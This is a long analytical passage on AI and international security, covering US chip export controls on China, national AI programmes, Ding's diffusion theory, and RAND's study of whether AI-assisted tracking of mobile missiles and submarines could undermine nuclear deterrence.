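Software usually spreads more easily than hardware, so CNAS and Horowitz both considered which of the two AI is. Horowitz used the Reaper, a remotely piloted American armed drone, as an example. A version that flew itself would look identical from the outside and differ in its software, but developing that software would take large amounts of computing power.

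CNAS concluded that AI is hard to obtain in some respects and easy in others. Training a system requires powerful hardware, but the trained system is software that can run on much less powerful machines, and in 2018 many trained systems were free to download. Access therefore depends partly on whether developers are willing to share their systems.

This is still a good description, except that hardware now matters after training too. CNAS was thinking of programs such as the facial recognition on a phone, which take very little computing to run. The large models of 2026 can work on a problem for hours, which takes far more. A country that wants millions of workers or soldiers to use such models needs data centres for that as well as for training.

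### Chips as a point of control

In May 2017, participants in the second RAND workshop discussed how AI might be controlled by restricting data, skilled people or processing hardware. Geist and Lohn reported that several AI researchers expected the shortage of talent to pass and training data to become less important as simulations improved. These researchers thought that some kind of control might still be possible through hardware, because only a few factories made components such as graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips best suited to machine learning.

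Many others at the workshop were sceptical. At the next one, most participants doubted that AI arms control was feasible or even desirable, and some thought it would require extreme measures such as interning AI researchers.

Five years later, in October 2022, the American government chose to restrict hardware, limiting the sale to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. This differed somewhat from the arms control that workshop participants had discussed, in which rivals accept limits on themselves. The United States wanted to slow one rival down while its own companies bought as many chips as they could.

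The policy has changed direction several times since then:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | The United States restricts advanced chips for China, and later tightens the limits |
| April 2025 | It halts sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed to comply with the limits |
| July 2025 | It lets H20 sales resume |
| January 2026 | It begins to consider sales of the more powerful H200 case by case |
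| August 2026 | China admits a limited number of H200s under its own import licences |
| 17 November 2026 | Nvidia says that it has stopped shipping them |
| 19 November 2026 | An American rule against remote use of advanced chips takes effect |

Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* describes the reversal over the H20, which took only three months. The H200 decision followed months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, according to Reuters reporting carried in AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). The American government also imposed a 25 per cent tariff on the chips, which pass through the United States on their way from Taiwan to China. The tariff suggests that the motives were partly commercial, since it is a little odd to tax a sale that one considers a danger to national security.

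By then the Chinese government was less eager to have the chips. In July 2026 an American official, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had arrived (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that American licences allowed each approved buyer up to about 100,000 chips, but most of these had to stay outside mainland China. Meanwhile, Chinese-made chips were taking over the market.

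Sales did pick up, and Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter ending 25 October. But around 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports, and several big internet companies had received only about 10,000 each. AsiaOne reported that Nvidia gave no reason for stopping its shipments and did not say whether it would resume them.

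The US and Chinese governments now both restrict the trade in these chips. The US government worries that the chips will strengthen China, while the Chinese government fears they will keep the country dependent on an American supplier.

Chips are also harder to control than uranium in one way, because people can use them from another country. Daniels and Chang observed in 2021 that computing power flows across borders more easily than most goods. A Chinese company that cannot buy a chip may be able to rent one in Malaysia over the internet. On 15 November 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced a rule to stop this, which it described as bringing remote access into line with the limits on physical shipments (BIS 2026).

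Under the rule, exporters need a licence to supply advanced chips to data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that they also need licences for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the final user is a qualifying American company. The rule is too new for anyone to know how well it works, but its reach shows how far a limit on one country has to expand to stay effective.

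It is hard to say whether the controls have achieved their purpose. Chinese developers have kept within months of the American leaders, so the controls have not stopped them from making good models. The controls may have had more effect on how much computing Chinese companies can do. Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia has far less computing capacity than the largest American site, and a shortage of chips limits how many experiments a company can run and how many customers it can serve. Without the controls, China might have closed the gap entirely, but it might also have been slower to develop its own chips. Nobody can observe either alternative, and supporters and critics of the policy tend to assume the one that suits them.

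The AI researchers at RAND were right that hardware would become the scarce input and that governments could restrict it, which many of their colleagues doubted. But restrictions work best while the other side depends on buying hardware, and they give it a strong reason to end that dependence.

### China, India and Russia

CNAS finished its analysis with studies of three countries that might challenge the American lead.

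It predicted that China would remain at the forefront, and gave private companies much of the credit. Baidu, which runs China's main search engine, opened a deep learning institute in 2013, well before the national plan. The government then chose a "national team" and assigned self-driving vehicles to Baidu, smart cities to Alibaba, medical imaging to Tencent and speech to iFlytek. More than 15 government bodies were jointly responsible for carrying out the plan. The city of Beijing announced a $2.12 billion park for up to 400 AI companies.

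CNAS was right about China's progress, but the national team was a poor predictor of which companies would drive it. GLM, the family of open models that did best in AISI's tests, comes from Zhipu, which researchers from Tsinghua University founded in 2019. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund in 2023. Alibaba makes widely used open models, but its assigned field was smart cities. The government helped create the skills and the demand, but it did not choose the companies that succeeded.

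India looked much weaker. One estimate was that AI could add $957 billion to its economy in 2035, but Indian AI start-ups had raised less than $100 million between 2014 and 2017, and many engineering colleges did not teach the subject well. Its defence ministry had run a centre for AI and robotics since 1986, whose work included a robot sentry. CNAS doubted that India could quickly overcome its shortages of data, money and experts, and India has not yet produced a model that competes with the leaders. In 2024 the government approved a programme of about $1.25 billion over five years, which is far less than the cost of one large data centre.

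In Russia, the defence ministry and arms manufacturers led work on AI. CNAS put total investment at only $12.5 million a year, but thought Russian military AI could still make a real difference on the battlefield. Its examples included a tank with an autonomous turret and a Kalashnikov machine-gun module that was supposed to find its own targets.

These showpieces have mattered little. In Syria in 2018, operators repeatedly lost contact with the Uran-9, a remotely controlled combat vehicle that Horowitz had mentioned. In Ukraine, Russia has relied far more on cheap, simple drones. Western sanctions have also made it harder for Russia to buy advanced chips. CNAS was right to focus on the army rather than on Russian technology companies, but it chose the wrong weapons.

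#### How the PLA expected to use AI

Kania's study of the PLA covers military thinking in much more detail than the CNAS chapter. Chinese strategists described a change from "informatized" warfare, which depends on information technology, to "intelligentized" warfare, in which AI would be just as essential. Wang Kebin, a senior officer, divided the earlier progress into two stages, digitising equipment and then networking it. The networks produced more data than officers could use, a problem AI was supposed to solve.

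The PLA had spent the 1990s and 2000s looking for what it called "trump card" weapons, aimed at weak points in American forces. Kania expected this to continue, for example with drone swarms that overwhelm an aircraft carrier's defences. But she also saw a new ambition to "leapfrog" the United States in fields where it had no settled lead. Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, who directed the military's science and technology commission, warned that "Whoever doesn't disrupt will be disrupted!"

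Some Chinese writers expected a "singularity" on the battlefield, the point at which combat becomes too fast for people to follow. Kania suggested that the PLA might be more willing than the U.S. military to let machines decide. She based this on how little PLA officers had said about the legal and ethical problems, which is weak evidence, since they may have discussed them outside public journals. She also thought the PLA would worry about keeping its machines under control.

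The outside evidence she collected was stronger for China's AI research than for its military use of AI. Chinese teams dominated the ImageNet contest in 2016 and 2017, and a Chinese start-up won a facial recognition prize from IARPA. China had published more papers on deep learning than the United States since 2014. Investors based in China had also put $19 billion into American technology companies between 2012 and mid-2017, but neither the investment nor the research shows that Chinese military units could use AI in a war.

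According to CSET, the Georgetown centre, Xi Jinping called in 2017 for faster "intelligentization", but in the same speech he gave the PLA until 2020 to achieve basic mechanisation. An army that does not yet have enough vehicles may find it hard to leapfrog its rivals. Kania (2018), in *New Frontiers of Chinese Defense Innovation*, also saw considerable obstacles to integrating the defence and commercial sectors, though American writers often treated that integration as already achieved.

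Eight years later, Nouwens (2025) concluded in *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs* that it is still not possible to measure accurately how far the PLA has built AI into its forces. The PLA has not fought a major war since 1979, so nobody has seen it use AI in one. If Horowitz is right that organisation matters most, the extent of this integration is the most important fact about Chinese military AI, and also the one outsiders know least about.

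### Advice for smaller forces

Most countries cannot hope to lead in AI. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Defense*, a study for the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies funded by the Dutch defence ministry, De Spiegeleire, Maas and Sweijs (2017) looked at what these countries should do. They thought most military planners took too narrow a view, imagining today's armed forces doing today's jobs with slightly better tools.

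The Dutch study therefore used a grid. One axis listed narrow AI, general AI that can match people at any task, and superintelligence. The other listed the armed forces, the defence ministry, the whole government, and a wider "ecosystem" of companies, researchers and citizens who could contribute to security. Nearly all military spending on AI went to narrow AI that helps soldiers fight. Since the United States and China would spend enormous sums there, the study advised smaller countries to watch the leaders and buy from them when a good opportunity arose. According to the study, smaller countries would get better value from using AI to prevent conflicts and to help society withstand attacks.

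This is sensible advice about expensive weapons, but Ukraine has shown that a poorer country can also do well in that corner of the grid if the weapons are cheap. Buying from the leaders also means depending on them. The American rule of November 2026 requires licences even for Singapore, which has close military ties to the United States, so a small country cannot assume it will always be allowed to buy. The Netherlands' influence over AI comes from ASML, which partly supports the idea that a small country should look beyond its defence industry.

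De Spiegeleire and colleagues also urged smaller states to start thinking about superintelligence and to take the initiative in international talks on its control. They reported that most experts expected general AI by mid-century. Such advanced AI was an unusual topic for a defence ministry's consultants in 2017, and neither Horowitz nor the CNAS authors gave it much attention.

### Ding on diffusion

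The political scientist Jeffrey Ding later developed the electricity analogy into a theory of how great powers rise. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Ding argued that, contrary to the common view, a country's rise depends more on how widely a general-purpose technology spreads through its economy than on whether it dominates the most exciting new industries.

Ding tested the idea on past industrial revolutions. In the late nineteenth century Germany led the world in chemicals, then the most scientific industry, but the United States became the leading economy. Ding attributed this to machine tools and interchangeable parts, which spread through American manufacturing because the country trained large numbers of ordinary mechanical engineers. In the 1980s Japan seemed to be winning in consumer electronics and memory chips, and many Americans expected it to overtake the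 United States. It did not, which Ding attributed to the faster spread of computers through the American economy and the number of people who could program them.

Horowitz and Ding use "diffusion" to mean different things, so their arguments look more opposed than they are. Horowitz means the spread of a technology from one country to another, which shrinks the leader's advantage. Ding means its spread within a country, from a few advanced companies to ordinary ones. An AI model can spread to another country in an afternoon, but hospitals and factories may take 20 years to learn how to use it. The country that learns faster can gain a lasting lead, even if other countries have the same technology.

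Ding and Allan Dafoe applied this to armed forces in *Engines of Power* (2023). They found that electricity took decades to change warfare, did so through many separate uses, and helped armed forces most where civilian industry had already adopted it. This casts some doubt on Horowitz's suggestion that commercial AI would narrow the gap between strong and weak armed forces, because a weak one may have the software but lack a civilian industry that has adopted AI.

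China looked weaker on this measure in the early 2020s than it did in research. Ding split the indicators in an international innovation index into those that measure new inventions and those that measure how widely a country uses existing technology. China ranked about 14th on average for invention and about 47th for use. Ding called this a "diffusion deficit" and compared China with the Soviet Union, which did excellent science but made poor use of it.

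The theory also changes how to read the state of Chinese AI in 2026. A lag of less than a year behind the best American models would matter very little to a factory that takes ten years to reorganise. China's developers give many of their models away, so a Chinese company can adopt one without waiting for an American licence or paying an American supplier. In August 2025 the government also set a target for adoption rather than invention, calling for AI devices and software agents to reach more than 70 per cent penetration by 2027. Chinese targets are often too optimistic, though, and a company can install software without getting much use from it.

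Ding's theory warrants caution. It rests on a few historical cases, and the United States had other advantages in all the later ones, including a huge domestic market. AI may also spread faster than electricity did, since most offices already have computers and internet connections, and a model can help people learn to use it.

A larger objection is that AI, unlike electricity, might be able to improve itself. If the best models speed up AI research enough, a lead of a few months could grow, and the country that invented them might stay ahead however well others used theirs. Horowitz briefly considered a similar possibility for general AI in 2018, but thought it unlikely that one country would get so far ahead that the others could not catch up. The gaps measured so far support him, but AISI's warning about the two closed models that jumped ahead in hacking ability in April 2026 is a reason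 to keep measuring.

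## AI, missile tracking and nuclear retaliation

Horowitz and Ding studied which countries would gain power from AI, while Geist and Lohn, at RAND, studied whether it could make nuclear war more likely. Geist and Lohn worried more about software that helps one country find another's missiles than about a computer taking control of them. A government that expects to lose its nuclear weapons in a surprise attack may build more of them, keep them ready to fire within minutes, or use them first.

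### Fifty experts and the year 2040

Nobody has fought a nuclear war with AI, so Geist and Lohn had no data to analyse. They relied on the judgment of the experts at their three workshops in 2017. The first took place at RAND's office in Santa Monica, and many of the 16 participants were RAND's own researchers. The organisers assumed that international politics would be easier to predict than AI, so they started with four political scenarios:

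- New START, the treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, collapses, and Russia gains a significant lead by the early 2030s.
- China gradually builds a long-range arsenal equal to those of the United States and Russia.
- Pakistan uses small nuclear weapons to make an invading Indian army withdraw.
- A collapsing North Korean government attacks South Korea, Japan and China.

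The participants worked out what forces each country would have and then looked for uses of AI that might interest that country. Parts of the Russian and Chinese scenarios have since come true. New START expired in February 2026, though Russia has not pulled far ahead. China is building silos for 350 new long-range missiles by the 2030s, according to *Is the Hunt Back On?* from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington.

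Nineteen people attended the second workshop, in San Francisco. Seven worked on AI, five on national security, three on both and four on neither. One group, mostly nuclear specialists, concluded that AI could track the weapons a country keeps for retaliation. Another group, which included a prominent expert on programs that learn to generate convincing fakes, disagreed. It thought states could use such techniques to hide their launchers. The nuclear specialists seem to have been more confident in AI than some of the people who worked on it.

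Fifteen people attended the last workshop, in Arlington, Virginia. Eight worked on nuclear issues, five worked on AI, mostly AI policy, and two knew how the Pentagon buys weapons. When asked how they would defeat a tracking system, they suggested attacking its sensors and communications rather than its AI. They also saw many weaknesses in American plans for new missiles, submarines and bombers, but no obviously better alternative. Advisers to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit organisation, later raised a similar worry, that rapid commercial innovation could undermine a programme of replacing Cold War weapons with newer ones (NTI, 2025).

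Fifty people is a small group, and RAND chose whom to invite. Geist and Lohn did not hold votes or ask for probabilities, so readers can judge how many people held an opinion only from phrases such as "participants seemed to agree". They also mention no participants from Russia, China or any other foreign nuclear power, although much of their argument concerns what those governments would fear. They chose 2040 as the horizon for the exercise rather than calculating it, but RAND's press release, *By 2040, artificial intelligence could upend nuclear stability* (2018), made it sound a little more like a forecast.

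Later researchers fixed some of these problems. For *Artificial Intelligence, Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* (Boulanin, Saalman and colleagues, 2020), the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) held workshops over two years in Europe, Asia and the United States, including one in Beijing. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) surveyed more than 100 national security practitioners and published numerical results, with support from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for tighter control of AI. But a larger group of experts still has no experience of the event in question. Researchers also still commonly rely on invited gatherings. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), for example, summarises a roundtable held that February.

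### Three kinds of stability

Deterrence means using the threat of retaliation to prevent an attack. The threat is believable only if some weapons, called a second-strike force, would survive the enemy's first strike. In the later Cold War, each superpower had enough of these weapons to destroy the other even after an all-out attack, a situation known as mutual assured destruction. Neither government liked this situation. Ronald Reagan wanted a missile defence that would make nuclear weapons obsolete, and the Soviet Union had an elaborate civil defence programme.

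A state with allies has two further tasks, which Lohn and Geist (2018), in *Will artificial intelligence undermine nuclear stability?*, called assurance and reassurance. It must assure its allies that it would fight for them, and reassure its enemies that it will not attack unprovoked. These aims often conflict. Denis Healey, a British defence minister, reckoned that a 5 per cent chance of American retaliation would deter the Russians, but that Europeans needed a 95 per cent chance to feel safe. The United States built a huge arsenal partly to satisfy the Europeans, and Soviet leaders suspected that it was preparing a first strike.

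Strategic stability exists when nuclear adversaries have no strong incentive to provoke or attack each other. Geist and Lohn divided it into three kinds:

| Kind of stability | When it exists |
|---|---|
| First-strike stability | No state can attack out of the blue without fearing a devastating reply |
| Crisis stability | Leaders can get through a confrontation, such as the one over Cuba in 1962, without escalating |
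| Arms race stability | No state has a military advantage that it could exploit, so rivals feel less need to catch up |

It is hard to protect against a surprise attack, prevent accidental war in a crisis and avoid an arms race all at once. A large force that retaliates almost automatically is the best protection against a surprise attack, but in a crisis a false alarm could set it off. A country could instead build so many launchers that some are sure to survive. Its rival cannot easily tell whether the extra launchers are for retaliation or for an attack, and may respond by building more of its own.

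AI could upset this balance by making retaliation doubtful in some situations, especially where a country has promised to defend an ally, even if it didn't make a nuclear war winnable. The number of nuclear states makes this worse. In the 1970s, as Lohn and Geist pointed out, four of the five declared nuclear powers aimed their weapons mainly at the Soviet Union, but there are now nine nuclear states with overlapping rivalries. The United States wants to be able to find North Korea's mobile launchers. Russia and China fear that it could later use the same technology against theirs, and an American promise not to do so would probably not reassure them.

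### Four futures and three camps

Geist and Lohn described four ways in which AI might develop. Progress could level off or continue steadily. It could also jump ahead in what they called a "limited breakout", leaving machines much better than people at some tasks and worse at others, or it could produce superintelligence. They spent little time on the first and last, because a plateau would leave the nuclear balance much as it was, and a superintelligence would either save or destroy humanity whatever nuclear strategists did. Steady progress and a limited breakout would look much the same by 2040, so they treated the two together.

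They also sorted the experts into three camps, with names of their own.

| Camp | If AI stalls | If AI advances but still makes mistakes | If superintelligence arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complacents | Likely | Too little data, and problems too complex even for advanced AI | Unlikely, but probably safer than people |
| Alarmists | Unlikely | Programs that barely work would alarm rivals and could fail in use | Inevitable in the end, and likely to destroy humanity |
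| Subversionists | Neutral | Enemies could trick the AI, which could cause a disaster or restore confidence | Hard to trick and hard to control |

The names are a bit unfair, since "complacent" is an odd word for an engineer who has looked at a problem and thinks it is too hard. Geist and Lohn admitted that the AI researchers at the workshops were probably more interested in safety than most of their profession, so this camp may have been more common in the profession than it was at the workshops.

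AI has advanced a great deal since 2017, so the guess that it would plateau looks like the weakest of the four so far. That doesn't settle the argument between the camps, because the Complacents also said there was too little data and that machines would struggle to tell real launchers from decoys. Better models don't automatically solve either problem. The Subversionists' argument can support opposite conclusions, because a country will feel safer if it can fool its enemy's tracking software but may be tempted to attack if it thinks it can fool the enemy's warning system.

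### Why finding a launcher is not enough

Missile silos cannot move, so they rely on concrete for protection, which accurate warheads have made much less effective. According to the Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, a brief on work by the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 per cent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about a 90 per cent chance by 2017. The large nuclear powers have therefore come to rely heavily on submarines, and Russia and China also carry missiles on huge lorries. An attacker must find these weapons before destroying them, and AI might help with the search.

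Researchers on a US project called the Survivable Adaptive Planning Experiment tried to use the AI of the 1980s, programs that followed expert rules, to turn reconnaissance reports into plans for attacking Soviet mobile missile launchers. B-2 bomber crews would then have carried out the plans, but the technology was not good enough. In the 1991 Gulf War, American and allied pilots hunted for Iraq's mobile missile launchers, and an official American survey later found no indisputable proof that they had destroyed any.

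Software has become far better at picking a vehicle out of an image, but the vehicle can drive away while the weapon is on its way. A launcher travelling at speed *v* for a time *t* can be anywhere within a distance *vt* of where the sensor last detected it. This circle has an area of π(*vt*)², which grows with the square of the time. At 40 kilometres an hour, a launcher can be 10 kilometres away after 15 minutes, somewhere in a circle about the size of Malta. After 30 minutes the circle is four times as large.

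A mobile launcher can keep moving from the moment a sensor takes its picture until the weapon arrives, so AI can help by shortening the delay between the picture and the weapon's launch. Suppose that analysts need 30 minutes to study an image and the weapon then flies for 15. If software cuts the analysis to one minute, the total falls from 45 minutes to 16, and the circle within which the launcher could be shrinks to nearly one-eighth of its area. Better software cannot remove the 15 minutes of flight. The circle is a simplification, because launchers often keep to roads, which makes them easier to find, and can hide in tunnels, which makes them harder to find.

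Geist and Lohn reported results from a RAND model that accounted for sensors, image processing, weapon speed and the area each weapon could destroy. Even with good tracking, an attacker firing from far away would need several large nuclear warheads for every launcher. Fewer or smaller weapons would be enough only if the attacker based them very close by. The research behind the model is unpublished, so outsiders cannot check its assumptions, though the geometry makes the general result believable.

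One way around the problem is to send the weapon new directions during flight. Geist and Lohn thought this would still require extremely sophisticated guidance. Nuclear weapons pose a further difficulty. As Press explained in *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, the United States generally avoids making them depend on outside signals, because an enemy could jam the signals or use them to break into the weapon. Conventional missiles can take updates more easily, which is one reason Russia and China worry about them.

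If closeness matters so much, weapons near a country's borders are the main concern. Geist and Lohn expected even these to give an attacker only a few minutes in which a strike might work. The attacker would feel pressure to act in that time, and the defender to fire before losing its missiles. Geist and Lohn suggested that rivals could agree to keep such weapons a certain distance from each other's mobile launchers, with some way to verify compliance.

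This proposal makes sense in that distance gives the defender time. But it would be hard to apply to aircraft and ships, which can return within hours, and countries want the same missiles for conventional wars. Governments have since moved in the opposite direction. In 2019 the United States left a treaty that had banned American and Russian land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, after years of accusing Russia of breaking it. In April 2024 the US Army took a launcher for missiles of this type to the Philippines, and China objected.

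The June 2025 war between Israel and Iran is a rough test of how much distance matters. Israeli aircraft hunted Iran's missile launchers from over Iran itself, and Israel said it had destroyed about half of them in 12 days. Iran still fired roughly 550 ballistic missiles in that time. Hunting launchers is clearly more practical than it was in 1991, at least against a country with weak air defences. But Iran's missiles carried conventional explosives, and a nuclear state with half its launchers left could still destroy its attacker's cities.

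### Status-6 and the effect of belief

Geist and Lohn's central claim was that a tracking system could be dangerous even if it did not work, as long as the other side believed that it might. A government cannot test its enemy's secret software, and it would rather spend money on a threat that turns out to be imaginary than ignore a real one. They thought a system that nearly worked might be even more dangerous than one that did, because nobody would know what would happen if someone used it.

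Their main example was a Russian weapon called Status-6. In November 2015 Russian television showed a secret briefing slide about it, supposedly by accident, though most Western observers thought the leak was deliberate. The slide described a drone shaped like an enormous torpedo, with a nuclear reactor, a very large nuclear warhead and a range of up to 10,000 kilometres. If the United States had attacked Russia first, the drone would cross the ocean and explode on the American coast. Radio barely works underwater, so the drone would have to steer around American defences by itself, and the Russian press reported that it used AI to do so.

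Geist and Lohn saw Status-6 as a sign that Russia no longer trusted its ordinary missiles to survive an American attack and get past American defences. They expected more weapons like Status-6 if AI made Russia's launchers easier to find.

Russia's fear was probably real, but Status-6 is weak evidence that AI caused it. Missile defences and accurate conventional weapons were enough to worry Russian planners, even without tracking software. Soviet engineers had also worked on a giant nuclear torpedo in the early 1950s. It is also uncertain whether the drone uses AI, since a torpedo can follow a planned route without much intelligence, and newspapers may use the term "artificial intelligence" because it appeals to readers.

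It isn't clear that Status-6 makes a first strike more likely. The drone needs days to cross an ocean, so it is useless for a surprise attack on American missiles, but it would make retaliation more certain. By Geist and Lohn's definitions, it could therefore help first-strike stability, though it may encourage an arms race.

Russia later renamed the drone Poseidon, and in October 2025 Vladimir Putin announced a successful test under nuclear power. Horowitz (2026) reported in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that experts still disagreed about whether the system existed and, if so, how close it was to deployment.

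The Sarmat, a new Russian missile, fits the claim better. Around 2000, Russia planned to scrap its large silo-based missiles and rely on mobile ones. According to Geist and Lohn, its leaders then grew so worried about the mobile launchers that they returned to large missiles in silos. These would probably not survive an attack, so Russia would have to fire them while American warheads were still in the air, leaving its president minutes to decide whether an alarm is real. If fear of better tracking contributed to the return to silos, that fear has already made an accident more likely, whether or not the tracking would have worked.

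Davis (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence on the Battlefield*, also wrote that "perceptions" of an ability to target missiles could disturb deterrence, as the ability itself could. Boulanin and colleagues suggested that even a rival's investment in AI unrelated to nuclear weapons might cause alarm. But they found it hard to imagine AI alone causing a nuclear war, and thought political tension and poor communication would matter at least as much. They also pointed out that a weaker country could use AI to improve its forces, which might make the balance more stable.

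The claim is hard to disprove, because someone can explain almost any new weapon as a reaction to fear. Submarine history offers a better test. According to the Belfer Center, American submarines followed every Soviet missile submarine on patrol during parts of the Cold War. The threat to Soviet retaliation was real, but it did not cause a crisis, probably because Soviet leaders did not know how serious it was. They learned more from John Walker, an American naval officer who began selling them secrets in the late 1960s, and then put more effort into building quieter submarines. This supports Geist and Lohn's view that belief matters more than ability, but it also shows that a frightened government may respond fairly harmlessly.

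### Hiders and seekers

In *The New Era of Counterforce*, published in the spring of 2017 just before the RAND workshops, Lieber and Press argued that better accuracy and better sensors were together making nuclear forces vulnerable again. They said mobile missiles were getting harder to hide, though not that they were easy to find. They concluded that the United States should improve its ability to destroy enemy nuclear weapons and avoid reducing its own arsenal, because a smaller arsenal gives an attacker fewer targets to hit.

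This advice is hard to reconcile with the RAND study. If Geist and Lohn are right, an open American effort to find other countries' launchers would frighten Russia and China. Lieber and Press accepted that it might cause arms races, but they argued persuasively that the United States needs better sensors and precise missiles for conventional wars and will build them anyway. Its rivals will then feel threatened even if Washington gives up on nuclear counterforce.

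Press updated the argument in 2023. Drones can now watch a site for long periods, where satellites used to take occasional pictures. This helps analysts learn how a country normally moves its forces. Other sensors detect ground vibrations or vapours leaking from a building, and AI helps sort through all the data.

Satellites have improved fastest of all. In *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, Fetter and Sankaran (2024) compared a French imaging satellite from the 1980s, which cost $200 million and weighed 1,800 kilograms, with a modern SkySat from the American company Planet. The SkySat costs less than $5 million, weighs 110 kilograms and shows details 20 times smaller. Launch prices fell from about $65,000 per kilogram on the Space Shuttle to about $1,500 on a Falcon Heavy rocket.

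Planet's satellites cannot yet track a mobile launcher continuously. Its 21 SkySats photograph a given place about six times a day, or once every four hours on average. A launcher moving at 40 kilometres an hour could travel 160 kilometres between pictures. Planet hopes to reach 30 pictures a day, which would cut the distance to 32 kilometres. Cloud also blocks ordinary cameras. Military satellites do better, and radar works at night and in bad weather, but governments do not publish how well they can follow a vehicle.

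Cheap satellites also help the defender. Fetter and Sankaran noted that a country could replace its few large warning and communication satellites with many small ones, which an enemy would struggle to destroy. A government that trusts its warning system and its communications with its forces has less reason to launch early.

#### How complete must an attack be?

A counterforce attack has to be almost perfect, because each surviving missile can destroy a city. If an attacker has an independent 95 per cent chance of destroying each of 100 launchers, five survive on average, and the chance of destroying all 100 is only 0.6 per cent. Even at 99 per cent per launcher, the chance of destroying them all is about 37 per cent. Missile defences might stop a few of the surviving missiles, but few leaders would risk their capital city on that. In practice, the failures would also be correlated, because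 a single software error could cause the attacker to miss a whole group of launchers.

A country with only ten launchers is more vulnerable. An attacker with a 95 per cent chance of destroying each one would destroy all ten about 60 per cent of the time. Better tracking therefore threatens North Korea much more than Russia, and it may explain part of China's nuclear expansion.

Experts disagree about how certain retaliation has to be. Press described optimists, who think that even a small chance of losing a city will deter almost anyone, and pessimists, who want retaliation to be certain because deterrence has to work against a desperate wartime leader. Nearly all nuclear governments have sided with the pessimists when planning their own forces. China was long an exception and accepted a small, vulnerable arsenal, but it has started to build a much more secure one. Governments that want retaliation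 to be this certain will react to fairly small improvements in tracking, which makes Geist and Lohn's claim about belief more plausible.

#### Geist's second look

Geist was much more sceptical about tracking in a 2023 book. Lin (2025) reviewed the book in *More Data Is Not the Answer* and explained its two main arguments.

Data can be false because an enemy planted it or a sensor is faulty. More data does not help unless analysts know which data to ignore. They need a theory for that, and if the theory is wrong, the extra data will mislead them.

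Geist's other argument comes from computational complexity, the branch of computer science that studies how much computation a problem requires. Many arrangements of forces could produce the same sensor reports, and a computer has to work out which one is real. New data rules out some possibilities but also gives the computer more to fit together. For some problems of this kind, the computation required grows much faster than the amount of data, so even an enormous computer would not finish in time.

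Geist's complexity argument is weaker than it sounds. As Lin acknowledged, it concerns the worst possible case, and real cases may be much easier. Approximate answers take far less computing, and an attacker needs to know only where some launchers are, not everything on the battlefield. The argument regains some force if the attacker has to find nearly all of the launchers, because that leaves little room for approximation.

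Geist's most convincing point is that states will respond as their rivals learn to find their weapons. They can build decoys and jam sensors, and they know their own forces well enough to test which tricks work, while the attacker has to guess. Karadeniz's (2025) review of the book, also titled *Deterrence under Uncertainty*, highlights Geist's idea of "fog-of-war machines", AI systems that a country would use to confuse the enemy. In FPRI's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020), Paul Bracken, an expert on nuclear strategy, likewise describes mobile missiles and the search for them as two systems that evolve in response to each other.

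Countermeasures can still reduce stability. One of Lin's examples was putting several warheads on each missile to get through missile defences. That worked, but it also let one missile destroy several enemy missiles in their silos, which made striking first more attractive. Geist and Lohn had criticised the Sarmat for the same reason. Decoys and camouflage are probably much safer responses than missiles that a country has to fire on warning.

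Press and Geist disagree about whether hiders or seekers will win, but both suggest that AI could affect stability even if retaliatory forces stay safe, which matters more for the RAND study. Press wrote that even sceptics accept that the people in charge of nuclear forces will have less confidence in those forces. Geist argued in *Deterrence under uncertainty* that the effect on stability could be huge.

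### Submarines

Submarines are harder to find than lorries and matter more, because the United States, Britain and France rely heavily on them. Horowitz described how an enemy might place sensors in narrow passages, such as the waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, and use AI software to pick out a submarine's faint signals. Underwater drones could then follow the submarine.

He was not convinced that this would work. A small drone has little room for batteries and cannot easily report what it finds, since water blocks most radio signals. It must also be quiet, or the submarine will hear it. Covering even a narrow passage would take a great many sensors. AI can analyze the sounds better, but it would not remove the limits on power and communication.

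An OpenAI paper on international security describes a longer-term scenario in which, by 2030, AI speeds up research on undersea sensing tenfold, so that ten years of work produce a century's worth of progress. By 2040, before the last of the American navy's 12 planned Columbia-class submarines first goes on patrol, detection technology would be decades beyond what anyone had expected the submarine to face in its whole working life.

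This is a thought experiment, and OpenAI does not claim to know that research will speed up that much. Progress in sensing also requires experiments at sea and new equipment, which AI may not speed up as much as it does programming. The same research could make submarines quieter too. But the paper is right that navies design submarines to last about 40 years and cannot easily replace a fleet if the assumptions behind it fail.

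### The debate in 2025 and 2026

Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, and Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment, discussed nuclear deterrence in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organisation. According to the interviewer, Rodriguez, their main point is that no country can use AI to dominate the world while its rivals can still retaliate with nuclear weapons. AI's effect on second-strike forces may therefore matter more than its effect on economies and conventional armies.

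Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argued that a large lead in AI could undermine this protection. A country that crippled its rival's nuclear forces in a first strike could start and end a war within hours. The argument depends on the lead being large, and so far rivals have stayed within months of the leaders. The leader would also need many satellites, sensors and missiles, which take years to build. Geist and Lohn similarly assumed in 2017 that AI would change much faster than weapons. A rival would see much of the construction and have time to respond, though perhaps by expanding its arsenal.

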